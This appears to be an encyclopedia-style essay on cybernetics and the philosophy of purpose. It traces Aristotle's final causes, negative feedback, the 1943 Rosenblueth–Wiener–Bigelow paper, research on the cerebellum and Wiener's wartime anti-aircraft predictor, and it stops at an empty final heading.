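# Cybernetics and the philosophy of purposive machines

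## Final causes, mechanism and negative feedback

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named it in 1948, from the Greek for steering a ship. Its best-known philosophical claim dates from 1943, when Wiener, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the engineer Julian Bigelow argued that some machines have purposes in the same sense as animals do, because both use their own errors to correct their behaviour. Some philosophers objected that a purpose requires a mind, others that it requires a living body, and others that it requires a certain kind of flexibility or a history of selection. Philosophers also disagreed about whether a machine must represent its goal, whose goal it pursues, and whether an observer can establish which goal it has. Researchers now ask the same questions about AI agents, which are AI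 systems that act over many steps to complete a task.

The dispute draws on the engineering of self-regulating machines and on an older argument, beginning with Aristotle, about whether nature has purposes.

### Aristotle's final cause

Aristotle held that we know a thing only when we know why it is so, and that "why?" has four kinds of answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Causality* illustrates them with a bronze statue. The bronze is the material cause, and the shape is the formal cause. The art of bronze-casting, which starts and directs the change, is the efficient cause. The statue is the final cause, since the caster makes the mould and pours the metal for the sake of it. Explaining something by its final cause, the end it serves, was later called *teleology*.

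Aristotle treats the art, rather than the artisan, as the efficient cause of a bronze statue because the steps from raw bronze to statue are the same whoever carries them out. The explanation therefore need not mention anyone's beliefs or desires. He wanted a pattern of explanation that would also apply to nature, where nobody deliberates.

Aristotle's test case was teeth. Front teeth come up sharp and good for tearing, molars broad and good for grinding. He held that they grow this way for biting and chewing, which is good for the animal. An opponent might call this a coincidence. Rain makes the corn grow, but it falls because vapour cools, not for the corn's sake. Perhaps teeth grow by material necessity too, and the animals with badly arranged teeth die. Aristotle replied that the arrangement is regular, and that coincidence does not explain a regularity. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of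 Philosophy points out, he was offering final causes as the best explanation of something that would otherwise have none, not proving that nature has ends.

The strength of the argument therefore depends on the rival explanation. The opponent's account already includes chance variation and the death of the unfit, and Von Glasersfeld (1990) remarks in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* that Darwin and Wallace could have found the main parts of their theory in it.

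### Why early modern science gave up final causes

In the 1640s, René Descartes told students of nature to look for efficient causes and leave final causes alone. He argued that because God is infinite and human understanding is limited, it would be presumptuous to think we share in God's plans. On his view, things may have ends, but physics cannot discover them.

A generation later, Baruch Spinoza denied that nature has ends at all. He argued that people act to get what is useful to them and, when they don't know what caused an event, assume that nature acts for a purpose too. In his example, a stone falls from a roof and kills a man, and a believer in final causes says it fell in order to kill him. If you reply that the wind was blowing and the man happened to be passing, the believer asks why the wind was blowing just then and why the man was passing. Every answer leads to another question,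 until you give up and appeal to the will of God, which Spinoza called the sanctuary of ignorance. He also objected that the doctrine of final causes mistakes causes for effects and effects for causes.

The mechanics of Galileo and Newton was very successful using efficient causes alone. Bertrand Russell, in a 1946 passage that Von Glasersfeld quotes, based the case against final causes entirely on this record. Russell thought nobody could have known in advance whether science should ask what purpose an event served or what earlier circumstances caused it, but experience showed that the second question led to knowledge and the first did not. On that view, a successful teleological science could in principle overturn the ban on final causes.

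Spinoza's complaint about reversed causes is more serious, and it has lasted. Aristotle's example of a final cause is a man who walks in order to be healthy. Suppose he takes up walking in March to be healthy by June. If the health is a cause of the walking, something in June brings about something in March. If he breaks a leg in April and is not healthy in June, the supposed cause never exists, yet it is still true that he walked for the sake of health. Philosophers call the supposed influence of later events on earlier ones *backward causation*. The philosopher Ernest Nagel described the belief that future events help to bring themselves about as "a species of superstition". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* reports that in 1988 the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr still counted this worry among the reasons why talk of ends in biology remained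 controversial.

Von Glasersfeld argues that the man who walks for his health does so because he presently wants to be healthy and believes, from past experience, that walking produces health. Both the wish and the belief exist before he takes the first step. His future health figures in the explanation only as something he has in mind, not as a cause of his walking.

This seems right about people, and it handles the case of the broken leg, but it doesn't work for teeth, which have no thoughts. For teeth, a defender of Aristotle can say that he never meant a final cause to act from the future, since his word is closer to "explanatory factor" than to the modern "cause". That removes the paradox, but the defender must then show how an end can explain anything if it neither produces the effect nor exists as a thought in someone's mind.

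### Knives and animals

In 1790, Immanuel Kant compared organisms with artefacts. As Nahas (2025) describes the comparison in *Organisms as Agents*, both show an intricate order that the powers of matter alone would be very unlikely to produce. But organisms also grow, repair themselves and reproduce, and no artefact Kant knew of did any of these things.

The contrast gives two senses of purpose. A knife's purpose is *extrinsic* because it comes from somebody who made the knife or uses it to cut. An animal's growth and survival seem to be *intrinsic* purposes, which are the animal's own ends and are served by its own activity. Kant located the difference in organisation, since each part of an organism is both a means to the others and an end that the others serve.

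Nahas concludes that extrinsic purpose depends on someone else's purposes. If a knife is for cutting only because a cook wants things cut, then the cook must have purposes in the full sense before the knife can have one in the lesser sense. A world in which all purposes were extrinsic would therefore make no sense. Anyone who credits a machine with a purpose has to say which sort it is.

Kant thought that human beings cannot make sense of organisms without the idea of purpose. But in *Critique of Judgment* he denied that we can settle whether an author with intentions actually produced them.

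### Vitalists and mechanists

By 1900 almost all biologists accepted that digestion and muscle contraction were physical and chemical processes. They still disagreed about whether physics and chemistry could also explain the development and behaviour of the organism as a whole. *Mechanists* held that they could, while *vitalists* held that something non-physical guides both.

The German embryologist Hans Driesch had the most carefully worked-out vitalist argument, which he based on experiments. A piece cut from certain early embryos develops into a complete but smaller animal, almost regardless of where the cut falls and, within limits, how much it removes. If a machine inside the embryo directed development, where "machine" means any definite arrangement of physical and chemical parts, every piece that can form a whole animal would have to contain the whole machine. But the possible pieces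 overlap, so the same bit of tissue would have to be one component of the machine in one piece and a different component in another. No machine stays the same machine when someone removes or rearranges its parts at will, so Driesch concluded that the embryo contains no such machine. He called the non-physical factor that he put in its place *entelechy*, a word he took from Aristotle.

In *The Organism as a Whole* (1916), the German-American physiologist Jacques Loeb defended mechanism against Driesch. He objected that Driesch treated the egg as though it had no structure, when its simple physical and chemical structure was enough to fix the first steps of development. This is not quite fair, because Driesch had granted that the embryo has poles and two sides. His difficulty was that so little structure seemed unable to determine the position of every organ.

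Loeb's case was stronger on behaviour. Many animals move towards light, which looks like a purposeful search. He argued that such movements were proving to follow the Bunsen-Roscoe law, by which the chemical effect of light equals its intensity multiplied by the length of exposure. If a simple physical law explains the movement, there is no need for a guiding agency, just as gravitation removed the need for design to explain the paths of the planets. He added that some animals turn towards light although they never need to, and that many react in definite ways to an electric current, which they would never meet outside a laboratory. He thought living bodies seem harmonious because we see a biased sample, in which the failures go unnoticed. He estimated that of 100 million conceivable crosses between species of bony fish, not many more than 10,000 could live and breed.

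All of this explains purpose away. Loeb had no account of what distinguishes a purposive process from any other, and naming an entelechy does not supply one. Nahas recounts that the Princeton psychologist Howard Warren complained in 1916 that neither side had adequately explained what purpose is. Warren also pointed out that arguments like Driesch's rule out only the machines people have thought of so far, and "our knowledge of mechanical possibilities is not yet complete". He gave the governor of an engine as an example of a mechanical process that might count as purposive without an entelechy inside it.

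### Watt's governor and the feedback loop

Early steam engines ran faster when the boiler pressure rose and slower when the load grew. In 1788 the Scottish engineer James Watt fitted his engine with a device to hold the speed steady. As Cziko describes it in *The Engineering of Purpose*, two metal balls hang on either side of a vertical shaft that the engine turns. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards, and their movement partly closes the steam valve, so the engine slows. When it runs slow, gravity pulls the balls down, the valve opens wider, and the engine speeds up again.

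The balls are the *sensor*, since their height depends on the engine's speed. The *target* is the speed the engine is meant to keep, the *error* is the gap between the actual speed and the target, and the *correction* is the change in the flow of steam. Engineers call this *negative feedback*: a system senses such a gap and acts to shrink it. It is "feedback" because the result of the system's action returns to it as an input, and "negative" because the correction opposes the error.

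The target is the hardest of the four to locate. A governor's target is set by the weight of the balls and the geometry of the linkage, not by a number on a dial. Similarly, the float in a toilet cistern drops with the water and opens the valve, then rises as the cistern refills and shuts it. Moving the float along its arm changes the water level at which the valve shuts.

The open valve in a cistern lets the water rise, and the rising water closes the valve, so the valve indirectly closes itself. Cziko calls this circular causality, though each step still has an ordinary earlier cause. Low water opens the valve, and the tank fills later. It still makes sense to say that the valve opened in order to fill the tank. The cistern has no mind, yet it is tempting to explain its behaviour by the end it serves. Philosophers went on to argue about whether to accept such explanations.

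*Positive feedback* is the same kind of loop with the sign reversed, so a deviation produces more deviation. A microphone too near its loudspeaker picks up the amplified sound and sends it back to be amplified again, until the loudspeaker howls. A cistern with positive feedback would let in more water when it was already too full. Such a loop drives itself to an extreme, so it cannot hold anything at a target on its own.

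### A loop in numbers

The sign of the correction is not all that counts. Its size does too, and a few lines of arithmetic bring this out. Let the target be 10 and the starting state 0. At each step the system adds *k* times the remaining error:

new state = old state + *k* × (10 − old state)

Subtract both sides from 10 and the rule becomes simpler still:

new error = (1 − *k*) × old error

The initial error is 10, and everything afterwards depends on the multiplier 1 − *k*.

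| *k* | First three states | Errors (10 − state) | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5, 7.5, 8.75 | 5, 2.5, 1.25 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 15, 7.5, 11.25 | −5, 2.5, −1.25 | −0.5 |
| 2.2 | 22, −4.4, 27.28 | −12, 14.4, −17.28 | −1.2 |
| −0.5 | −5, −12.5, −23.75 | 15, 22.5, 33.75 | 1.5 |

With *k* = 0.5 the system makes up half the remaining distance each time and approaches 10 from below. With *k* = 1.5 it corrects too much, passes the target and has to come back. Engineers call this *overshoot*. It does no lasting harm here, because the error at each step is the same size as with *k* = 0.5 and only its sign alternates.

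With *k* = 2.2, each correction leaves a bigger error than the one before, so the swings grow without limit and the loop is *unstable*. The boundary is at *k* = 2, where the state alternates between 20 and 0 forever. Wiener and Bigelow knew this behaviour from real machines, which, according to Nahas, could overshoot a target, overcorrect the other way and stray further each time.

The last row shows positive feedback, where *k* is negative. The state runs away from 10 because every step goes in the wrong direction. With *k* = 2.2 the state also runs away, but because each step towards 10 goes too far. So a system can compare its state with a target and correct towards it at every step, and still never reach it.

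## The cybernetic view: purpose is behaviour corrected by its own error

In the seven-page paper *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) offered the explanation of purpose that Warren had found in neither the vitalists nor the mechanists, and they based it on negative feedback. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering says the new field began by extending the engineers' picture as far as it would go, from machines to animals and then to deliberate human action. Nahas estimates that the 1943 paper is now the most cited modern work on teleology.

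### Two ways to study a thing

Rosenblueth and colleagues begin with method. The *behaviouristic* method examines an object's output, which is any change the object produces in its surroundings, and the way this output depends on its input, which is any outside event that modifies the object. The *functional* method examines the object's structure and internal organisation, and treats its dealings with its surroundings as incidental. (The word "functional" can mislead, since many philosophers now use it for what a thing does regardless of what it is made of, which is nearly the opposite.)

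If you study a dog behaviouristically, you record what it does when a rabbit runs past, rather than tracing its nerves and muscles as you would in a functional study. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" uses the behaviouristic method to explain purpose, which makes it possible to compare animals with machines, because two things with very different insides can behave alike. Nahas points to a 1945 paper in which Rosenblueth and Wiener stated explicitly that different physical structures can give the same output for the same input.

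### The classification

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines behaviour as any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings. That includes the fall of a stone, so the term is useful only when behaviour is divided into narrower kinds.

| Kind of behaviour | Divides into | According to whether |
|---|---|---|
| All behaviour | active or passive | the object supplies the energy of its output |
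| Active | purposeful or random | an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal |
| Purposeful | feedback or non-feedback | signals from the goal modify it along the way |
| Feedback | predictive or non-predictive | the object extrapolates the goal's path |
| Predictive | first order, second order and so on | it must foresee one path or several |

A thrown stone is passive, and so is a soaring bird, which steers but takes its energy from the air throughout. An active object may use energy it stored earlier, as long as the present input does not power the output directly. Only active behaviour can be purposeful in this scheme, though Nahas notes that Rosenblueth and Wiener dropped this restriction in 1950.

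Behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal is "a final condition" in which the object "reaches a definite correlation in time or in space" with some other object or event. "Final" here means last in a sequence and does not refer to Aristotle's final cause. A goal is a relation between two things, so nobody has to have it in mind. A torpedo's goal, for example, is to be in the same place as the ship at the same time. The definition fits Watt's governor less well, because it holds the engine at a set speed for as long as the engine runs and never reaches a final condition.

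Rosenblueth and colleagues argue that only some machines are purposeful. People design roulette wheels to be purposeless. A clock has a purpose for its owner and moves in an orderly way, but its movement is not directed towards any final condition. People also use guns for definite purposes, but a gun works just as well when fired at random. By contrast, Rosenblueth and colleagues call a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism "intrinsically purposeful", and say that engineers coined the word *servomechanism* for machines of this kind.

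Kant would have classed the torpedo with the knife, since people made it to serve their own ends. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" uses "intrinsic" in a weaker sense than his. It means that reaching the target is part of how the torpedo works, which leaves open whose goal it is.

They use the word "feedback" only for the negative kind. Purposeful behaviour under the continuous control of its error is what they call *teleological*.

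Some purposeful behaviour is not guided by feedback while it is happening. A snake strikes at a frog so fast that a signal from its eyes probably could not reach its muscles in time to alter the strike. Similarly, a machine can be set to run into a lamp even though it cannot sense light. Continuous feedback works better, particularly when the target moves.

The last divisions concern prediction. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to, and nothing suggests that it anticipates where a moving source will go. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards a point ahead of the mouse. This is first-order prediction, because the cat must predict only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order, because the thrower must also predict the stone's path. Slings and bows require still higher orders, presumably because they add more motions to predict.

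A creature's senses limit what it can predict, because prediction needs information about time and at least one dimension of space. A bloodhound follows a trail without predicting anything, because the scent gives it only spatial information, with its strength indicating distance. The nervous system also limits prediction. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" suggests that a rat or a dog probably cannot manage third- or fourth-order prediction, and that this may be part of what separates human behaviour from that of other mammals.

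They regarded this scheme as one of several possible ones. Each division picks out one feature that interested them and leaves "an amorphous remainder", and they note that one could equally well divide behaviour by whether output is proportional to input. They preferred their own divisions because these highlight prediction and purpose and allow the same analysis to apply to machines and living things, however complex the behaviour.

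### A comparison of relations

Rosenblueth and colleagues held that machines and organisms share the same broad classes of behaviour, though some narrow classes are found only in one or the other. For example, no machine in 1943 could write a Sanskrit-Mandarin dictionary, and no known organism rolls on wheels.

The functional method instead reveals large differences between organisms and machines. Organisms consist largely of proteins and other colloids, while machines are made of metal. Electric currents are mainly movements of electrons in machines and usually movements of ions in organisms. Machines gain flexibility by doing things quickly one after another, and organisms by doing many things at once. A television receiver of the time scanned a picture point by point at about 20 million points a second, as if it had a single light-sensitive cell. A human eye has about 6.5 million cones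 and 115 million rods, but the fastest nerve fibres carry only about a thousand impulses a second.

These differences do not refute the comparison. Nahas distinguishes two kinds of analogy that people confuse. One lists the resemblances between two things and infers that they probably resemble each other in further ways, so every difference counts against it. The other compares two relations, as in "1 is to 2 as 5 is to 10". He reads the 1943 argument as the second kind, in which the torpedo is to the ship as the cat is to the mouse. An objector therefore has to show that the relation is different, not just that a torpedo is made of steel. The 1943 paper said that no qualitative difference between machines and organisms had yet appeared.

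### The machine that overshoots and the patient who spills

As an example of an unstable loop, Rosenblueth and colleagues imagine a machine that steers towards a moving light. When the light shifts, the machine overshoots by more with each correction and eventually misses the light altogether.

They explain that poorly damped feedback can become positive at certain frequencies of oscillation because corrections take time. If a correction arrives half a cycle late, the machine has already swung to the other side, and the push that should have brought it back sends it further out. Delay can therefore make strong corrections unstable. The simple loop that adds *k* times its error at each step settles when *k* is 1.5. If each correction responds to the error of one step earlier, the swings grow when *k* is 1.5 but still settle when *k* is 0.5.

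The authors saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. Such a patient shows no obvious disorder at rest, but when he carries a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely as the glass gets closer, and the water spills. They found the resemblance so vivid that they suggested a main function of the cerebellum was "the control of the feed-back nervous mechanisms involved in purposeful motor activity".

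In *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) describes how he, Bigelow and Rosenblueth arrived at this view. You decide to pick up a pencil without choosing which muscles to move, and unless you are an expert anatomist you do not know which ones are needed. Your movement then reduces the remaining distance to the pencil. Wiener and Bigelow concluded that the nervous system must receive continuous information about that distance. They reasoned that too much feedback should be as disabling as too little, and asked Rosenblueth whether any patients overshoot when they reach for something and go into uncontrollable oscillation. Rosenblueth immediately named a well-known condition, purpose tremor, which often accompanies injury to the cerebellum.

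Wiener compares this patient with another, in whom syphilis has damaged the spinal cord so that he no longer feels where his legs are. His muscles are strong, but he watches his feet as he walks and falls over if blindfolded. He lacks sensory feedback, while the man with the tremor receives it but responds in the wrong proportion.

Wiener called Rosenblueth's answer "a most significant confirmation" of the idea that voluntary movement depends on feedback. It was good evidence for that idea because Wiener and Bigelow had predicted the symptom before they asked whether it existed. It was much weaker evidence about what the cerebellum does, since damage to any part on which a feedback loop depends might make the loop oscillate, even if that part's function isn't to control feedback.

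### What became of the cerebellar hypothesis

Wiener thought the cerebellum probably uses feedback from the body to adjust the size of muscular responses. If so, people with cerebellar damage should make corrections of the wrong size.

In *Cerebellar patients have intact feedback control*, Zimmet, Cao and colleagues (2020) tested how patients use visual feedback. Eleven patients and eleven healthy people of similar age followed a moving dot with a cursor, which they controlled by bending one elbow. They could not see their arms. The dot's path combined fifteen sine waves, which made it very hard to predict. In some trials the cursor moved 35% further than the arm, and in others 35% less. Someone who ignored the cursor would have moved the same amount in both. Both groups moved less when the cursor exaggerated their movements and more when it understated them. The researchers found no significant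 difference between the groups, though with so few people they could have missed a modest one.

The patients' problem seemed to be timing. In the models that fitted best, patients acted on information about their own hand that was roughly 140 to 180 milliseconds old, while healthy people acted as though there were no delay. Since nerves take time to carry signals, Zimmet and colleagues infer that the healthy brain predicts where the hand is now and corrects the movement from that prediction. Engineers call this kind of controller a *Smith predictor*. It simulates the thing it controls and stores the result to compare with the actual feedback when it arrives.

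On this account, the patients can use feedback, but the information it gives them is out of date. The researchers reduced the first overshoot or undershoot of a reach by adjusting how the cursor responded to the arm's acceleration, though some oscillation around the target remained. The adjustment would not have helped people who could not use feedback.

The review *Cerebellar syndromes* reports a consensus that cerebellar damage impairs prediction because a *forward model* fails. A forward model is a mechanism in the brain that predicts the outcome of a command from present conditions. Research on speech supports this. When people hear their own vowels slightly altered as they talk, they compensate by adjusting their speech, and many studies find that people with cerebellar degeneration compensate too much. Pongos, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling framework disentangles cerebellar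 mechanisms in speech feedback control*, built five proposed functions of the cerebellum into one model of speech. They fitted the model to patients and to healthy speakers, then replaced the patients' values with healthy ones, one at a time. The reliability of the forward model made by far the largest difference, followed by the timing of movement. The processing of sensory errors, the closest of the five to the 1943 hypothesis, made little difference.

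Other results fit the lost-prediction explanation less well. Cao, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback and feedforward control are differentially delayed in cerebellar ataxia*, distinguished between movements people plan directly from a target and the corrections they make afterwards. Both had the same mathematical form in 17 patients as in 18 healthy people, but the patients were slower. Their planned movements lagged by 245 milliseconds, against 185 in the healthy group, and their corrections by 144, against 123. The patients' corrections were also about a quarter weaker. In simulations, giving patients corrections of normal strength made their tracking slightly worse. Weak corrections may therefore be a way of coping with delay, for the same reason that the smaller *k* is safer in a delayed loop. This is nearly the opposite of the excessive feedback that Wiener and Bigelow had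 in mind.

The tremor also has more than one possible source. Kakei, Manto and colleagues (2021), in *Pathophysiology of Cerebellar Tremor*, report that *intention tremor*, which grows as the hand nears a visible target, usually follows damage to the pathway from the cerebellum to the thalamus, and that damage to the cerebellar cortex alone usually does not cause it. They propose that irregular tremors arise when a faulty forward model no longer compensates for the delay in feedback. They trace a more regular kind to brainstem cells that fire in step and pass their rhythm to the motor cortex. An observer who sees only a shaking hand could mistake one kind for the other, so the resemblance to an unstable machine cannot by itself identify the cause.

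The 1943 comparison has therefore held up better than the hypothesis. Researchers still explain much cerebellar clumsiness as a problem of feedback and delay, but most now think the cerebellum's role is prediction. Rosenblueth and colleagues included prediction in their classification but did not connect it with the cerebellum. The phrase "main function" has held up even less well. In *How does the cerebellum contribute to cognitive functions?*, Diedrichsen and McDougle (2026) write that most of the human cerebellum probably has nothing to do with controlling movement, and that there is still no concise answer to what it does.

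### Teleology without final causes

Rosenblueth and colleagues thought teleology had been discredited mainly because people took it to imply backward causation. Scientists rightly rejected backward causation, but they rejected purpose along with it. To restore purpose without backward causation, Rosenblueth and colleagues restricted "teleological" to behaviour controlled by its own error. Teleology in this sense is opposed to non-teleology rather than to determinism, so a torpedo can be fully determined and still pursue a ship.

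They went further, and wrote that purposefulness "is quite independent of causality, initial or final". Nahas finds this odd. A goal that is a final state does not cause the behaviour leading up to it, but it seems unnecessarily radical to say that purpose has nothing to do with any kind of cause. He considers three readings of the claim.

Perhaps they meant to set aside only linear causation, because feedback is circular. But their remark concerns purposeful behaviour in general, and their own scheme includes purposeful behaviour without feedback. Perhaps they meant instead that talk of purposes describes behaviour or helps researchers study it, but doesn't explain it causally. The biologist Colin Pittendrigh and others later took the claim this way. Nahas finds this reading more plausible, though much depends on what the authors meant by "causality".

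He prefers to interpret the remark in terms of the two methods of study, the functional and the behaviouristic. The paper ends by calling causality a one-way functional relationship and saying that teleology is concerned with behaviour, "not with functional relationships". On his reading, causes would belong to the functional method and purposes to the behaviouristic one, and someone who asks how a future goal can push a present movement would be confusing the two.

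This reading fits the closing sentences best, but it is hard to reconcile with the paper's definitions. An output is a change that the object *produces*, an input is an event that *modifies* it, and teleological behaviour is behaviour that error *controls*. These words are all causal, and they all belong to the behaviouristic method. The paper would have done better to claim only that the goal is not one of the causes. That claim is enough to avoid backward causation, because the error that turns a torpedo's rudder is present before the rudder turns.

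Rosenblueth and colleagues leave Aristotle's question of what an end explains unanswered. They call purpose necessary for understanding certain behaviour, but never say how a goal that causes nothing helps explain it.

### The case for the view

If a homing torpedo and a shell are fired at the same ship and the ship changes course, the torpedo changes course too, while the shell carries on to where the ship would have been. An account of purpose that treats the two alike, because neither can think or because both are weapons, overlooks this difference in behaviour. A cat chasing a mouse differs from a cat falling off a shelf in the same way.

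Loeb had explained purposes away, and Driesch had added something non-physical to account for them. On the cybernetic view, purposive processes differ physically from others, and the difference can be present in an animal or a machine. Anyone who thinks a cat's chase also requires a mind or a vital force has to say what this adds to the pursuit beyond the correction of error. Cats may well have feelings about mice that torpedoes do not have about ships. This is consistent with the cybernetic claim that the purpose itself is common to both.

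Researchers can also test this view. If reaching for a glass depends on feedback, it should fail in the ways that feedback loops fail, as it does in the two patients in Wiener's book. Explaining the reach by an entelechy gives no reason to expect failures such as tremor.

### Does every purpose need feedback?

Rosenblueth and colleagues write that "all purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feed-back". But two sentences later they define a class of behaviour without feedback, which they have already classified as purposeful.

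Nahas suggests that the meaning of "feedback" has shifted. On his reading, every purposeful act needs a signal from the goal to start it, but only in teleological acts do signals continue to guide the behaviour. This has some support in the intervening sentence, where signals from the goal are necessary "at some time". It also fits the snake, which sees the frog before it strikes.

A single glimpse before a movement begins is not feedback in the paper's sense, however, because it does not measure the error of the movement. Counting it as feedback also does not help with the machine that someone sets to run into a lamp. That machine is insensitive to light and never receives a signal from the lamp. The person who aimed it saw the lamp, just as a marksman sees his target, so it is hard to see why the machine is purposeful if the gun is not.

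The authors could stop classing the machine as purposeful, and perhaps the snake too. Excluding the snake would be a loss, because its strike seems as clear a case of purpose as any in animals. Alternatively, they could give up the claim that all purpose requires feedback. Feedback would then define only teleological purpose, and purpose in general would rest only on the words "may be interpreted".

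### Interpretation or physiological fact?

Rosenblueth and colleagues knew that those words were vague, but defended them by pointing to voluntary action, where they said purpose is "not a matter of arbitrary interpretation but a physiological fact". When we decide to drink, we select a purpose and the movements follow automatically. They thought physiologists had failed to explain voluntary movement by stimulating the brain's motor areas because the electrode sets off the pathways to the muscles without setting off a purpose.

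This defence relies on evidence that the behaviouristic method excludes. People know what they intend by being aware of it, and the argument about electrodes concerns events inside the brain. Neither awareness nor a brain event is an output or a relation between output and input. The defence also does not extend to the torpedo, which is not aware of selecting anything. If human purposes are facts because of what happens inside people, the torpedo's purpose needs some other basis.

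The two statements could be reconciled by saying that observers find purposes by interpreting behaviour, and that something about the object makes the interpretation right or wrong, just as doctors interpret symptoms and the patient either has the disease or does not. The authors do not say this. They concede that their definition is "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless", but keep the concept because it is useful. On the last page they still write of the final state "interpreted as the purpose".

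Negative feedback is the obvious candidate for what makes it right to interpret a machine's behaviour as directed at a goal. It would explain why "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls the torpedo purposeful and the clock not. But an engineer normally finds out whether a machine has feedback by opening it up, which is the functional method. The paper's account requires that feedback be detectable from behaviour alone, and philosophers later disputed whether it is.

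## Where the cybernetic view came from and what became of it

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" appeared in January 1943, the same month a US government committee ended a weapons project that Wiener and Bigelow had worked on for two years. Historians disagree about how much the paper owes to that project and how much to older work in engineering, physiology and philosophy.

### The anti-aircraft predictor

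During the Second World War, a heavy anti-aircraft shell could take twenty seconds or more to reach a bomber, so gunners had to aim at where the bomber would be when the shell arrived. The simplest way to predict that position is to multiply the bomber's velocity by the shell's time of flight and add the result to the bomber's present position. Wiener (1942), in *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control*, explained that this is exact only if the bomber flies perfectly straight and the instruments make no errors. A tracking error that would hardly matter when aiming at the bomber's present position can make the prediction badly wrong.

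The *memory-point method*, which Wiener took as the standard to beat, shows why. Let *p* be the bomber's position now and *q* its position ten seconds ago. On a steady course it will travel twice as far in the next twenty seconds as it did in the last ten:

predicted position = *p* + 2 × (*p* − *q*) = 3*p* − 2*q*

If the trackers place the bomber 10 yards too far forward now, the prediction is 30 yards too far forward.

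Wiener first tried an electrical network whose output was meant to run ahead of its input, and simulated it on a mechanical calculating machine. It predicted well while the target flew straight. When the target turned onto a new straight course, the network overshot by a wide margin. Changes that made it more accurate also made it less stable.

He then turned to statistics. His new rule predicted the bomber's position twenty seconds ahead from a weighted sum of eleven positions, taken one second apart from ten seconds ago to the present. He chose the weights that minimized the average squared distance between predicted and actual positions. To find them he needed the *autocorrelation* of the flight path, which measures how closely the bomber's position at one moment is related to its position a given number of seconds later. Wiener admitted that squared distance was a poor measure of gunnery.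 A shell that misses by a mile is no more useless than one that misses by 100 yards, but squaring makes the first miss count about 310 times as much.

For a laboratory test, Bigelow replaced the pilot with a person using a hand control. Clockwork moved a spot of light across a wall, and the person tried to follow it with a second spot. The experimenters deliberately made the control feel misleading and had it set the second spot's speed instead of its position, so nobody could do the task accurately. One recorder traced the gap between the spots, while another received the same signal through a predicting circuit that the experimenters had adjusted from earlier runs.

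*Datum for its Own Annihilation* (Mindell, 1996) recounts that members of the National Defense Research Committee, which funded the work, saw the predictor in July 1942. George Stibitz operated it and felt it was reading his mind. Warren Weaver, who headed the committee's work on aiming guns, wondered whether the predictor was "a useful miracle or a useless miracle".

Wiener tested his method on records of two flights, numbered 303 and 304, from an army base in North Carolina, and counted any burst within 40 yards as a hit. He computed his weights from flight 303. On that flight his method came closer than the memory-point method in 90 of 134 predictions, but it scored only 43 hits to the memory-point method's 41. On flight 304, with the same weights, it scored 48 hits to the memory-point method's 53. In January 1943 he tried again, using statistics from both flights to correct a simpler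 method.

| Method | Hits on flight 303 | Hits on flight 304 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory point fixed at the start | 6 | 35 | 41 |
| Memory point ten seconds back | 22 | 55 | 77 |
| Fixed memory point with statistical correction | 23 | 49 | 72 |

The correction greatly improved the method with a fixed memory point, but the method with a moving memory point did slightly better and needed no statistics. Wiener concluded that his approach brought no practical improvement. He thought the main reason was that twenty seconds gives a pilot plenty of time to change course, intentionally or not.

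The historian of science Peter Galison nevertheless traces cybernetics to this machine. In the interview *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003), he argues that the enemy pilot's inaccessibility shaped the theory. Wiener could not question the pilot or look inside the cockpit, so he treated pilot and aircraft together as a *black box*, a device known only by how its outputs depend on its inputs. He later treated his own side's gunner the same way, and eventually human intention in general.

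This explains a good deal about the 1943 paper. Its behaviouristic method suits someone who can see only an aircraft's path. Its interest in prediction also fits, since a person throwing a stone at a moving target must allow for the paths of both, as a gunner must. But Galison goes too far when he describes the predictor as a machine that learned each pilot's habits during the flight. In the flight tests that Wiener reported, the weights came from flights recorded earlier.

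The dates also limit what the predictor can explain. Mindell notes that Rosenblueth described his work with Wiener and Bigelow at a scientific meeting in May 1942. That was two months before Stibitz felt as if the machine were reading his mind, and seven months before Wiener reported on the flight tests, so neither event can have prompted the collaboration. The light-spot experiments might have, since Wiener's report places them before the summer of 1942, although Mindell places them after that summer.

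### The engineers Wiener left out

In his memoirs, Wiener claimed credit for transferring the whole theory of the servomechanism to communication engineering. Mindell replies that communication engineers already had a theory of feedback. At Bell Telephone Laboratories, Harold Black, Harry Nyquist and Hendrik Bode had developed one to stop telephone amplifiers from oscillating. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Wiener taught, Harold Hazen had published a theory of servomechanisms. Wiener cited none of these men in his writings on cybernetics. He usually cited instead an 1860s paper on governors by the physicist James Clerk Maxwell.

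Engineers had also begun to treat the human operator as part of the loop. In May 1941, after visiting the army's anti-aircraft researchers, Hazen wrote to Weaver that they should study "the dynamic characteristics of the human being as a servo". A year later E. B. Ferrell of Bell Laboratories analysed a gunner tracking an aircraft through a telescope. The eye and brain detect the gap between the cross-hairs and the target, the muscles amplify the signal, and a handwheel turns the telescope to reduce the gap. Ferrell called this a negative feedback system and warned that badly timed signals would make the tracking jerky. According to Mindell, Wiener first discussed the operator as a feedback element in the spring of 1942, when such research was already under way.

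Wartime secrecy explains only part of Wiener's silence, since only two of the committee's eighty projects on control were his, but much of the earlier theory was in print and he knew several of the people involved. Mindell concludes that Wiener gave an inspired statement of ideas already widespread in control engineering.

This conclusion is convincing about the model of the human operator, but less so about purpose. Hazen wanted to know how operators respond so that engineers could build gun controls that worked well with them, and Ferrell wanted to prevent oscillation. Saying that a torpedo has a purpose in the same sense as the sailor who fires it is a further step, and Mindell's evidence does not show that anyone took it before Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow.

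### Cannon and homeostasis

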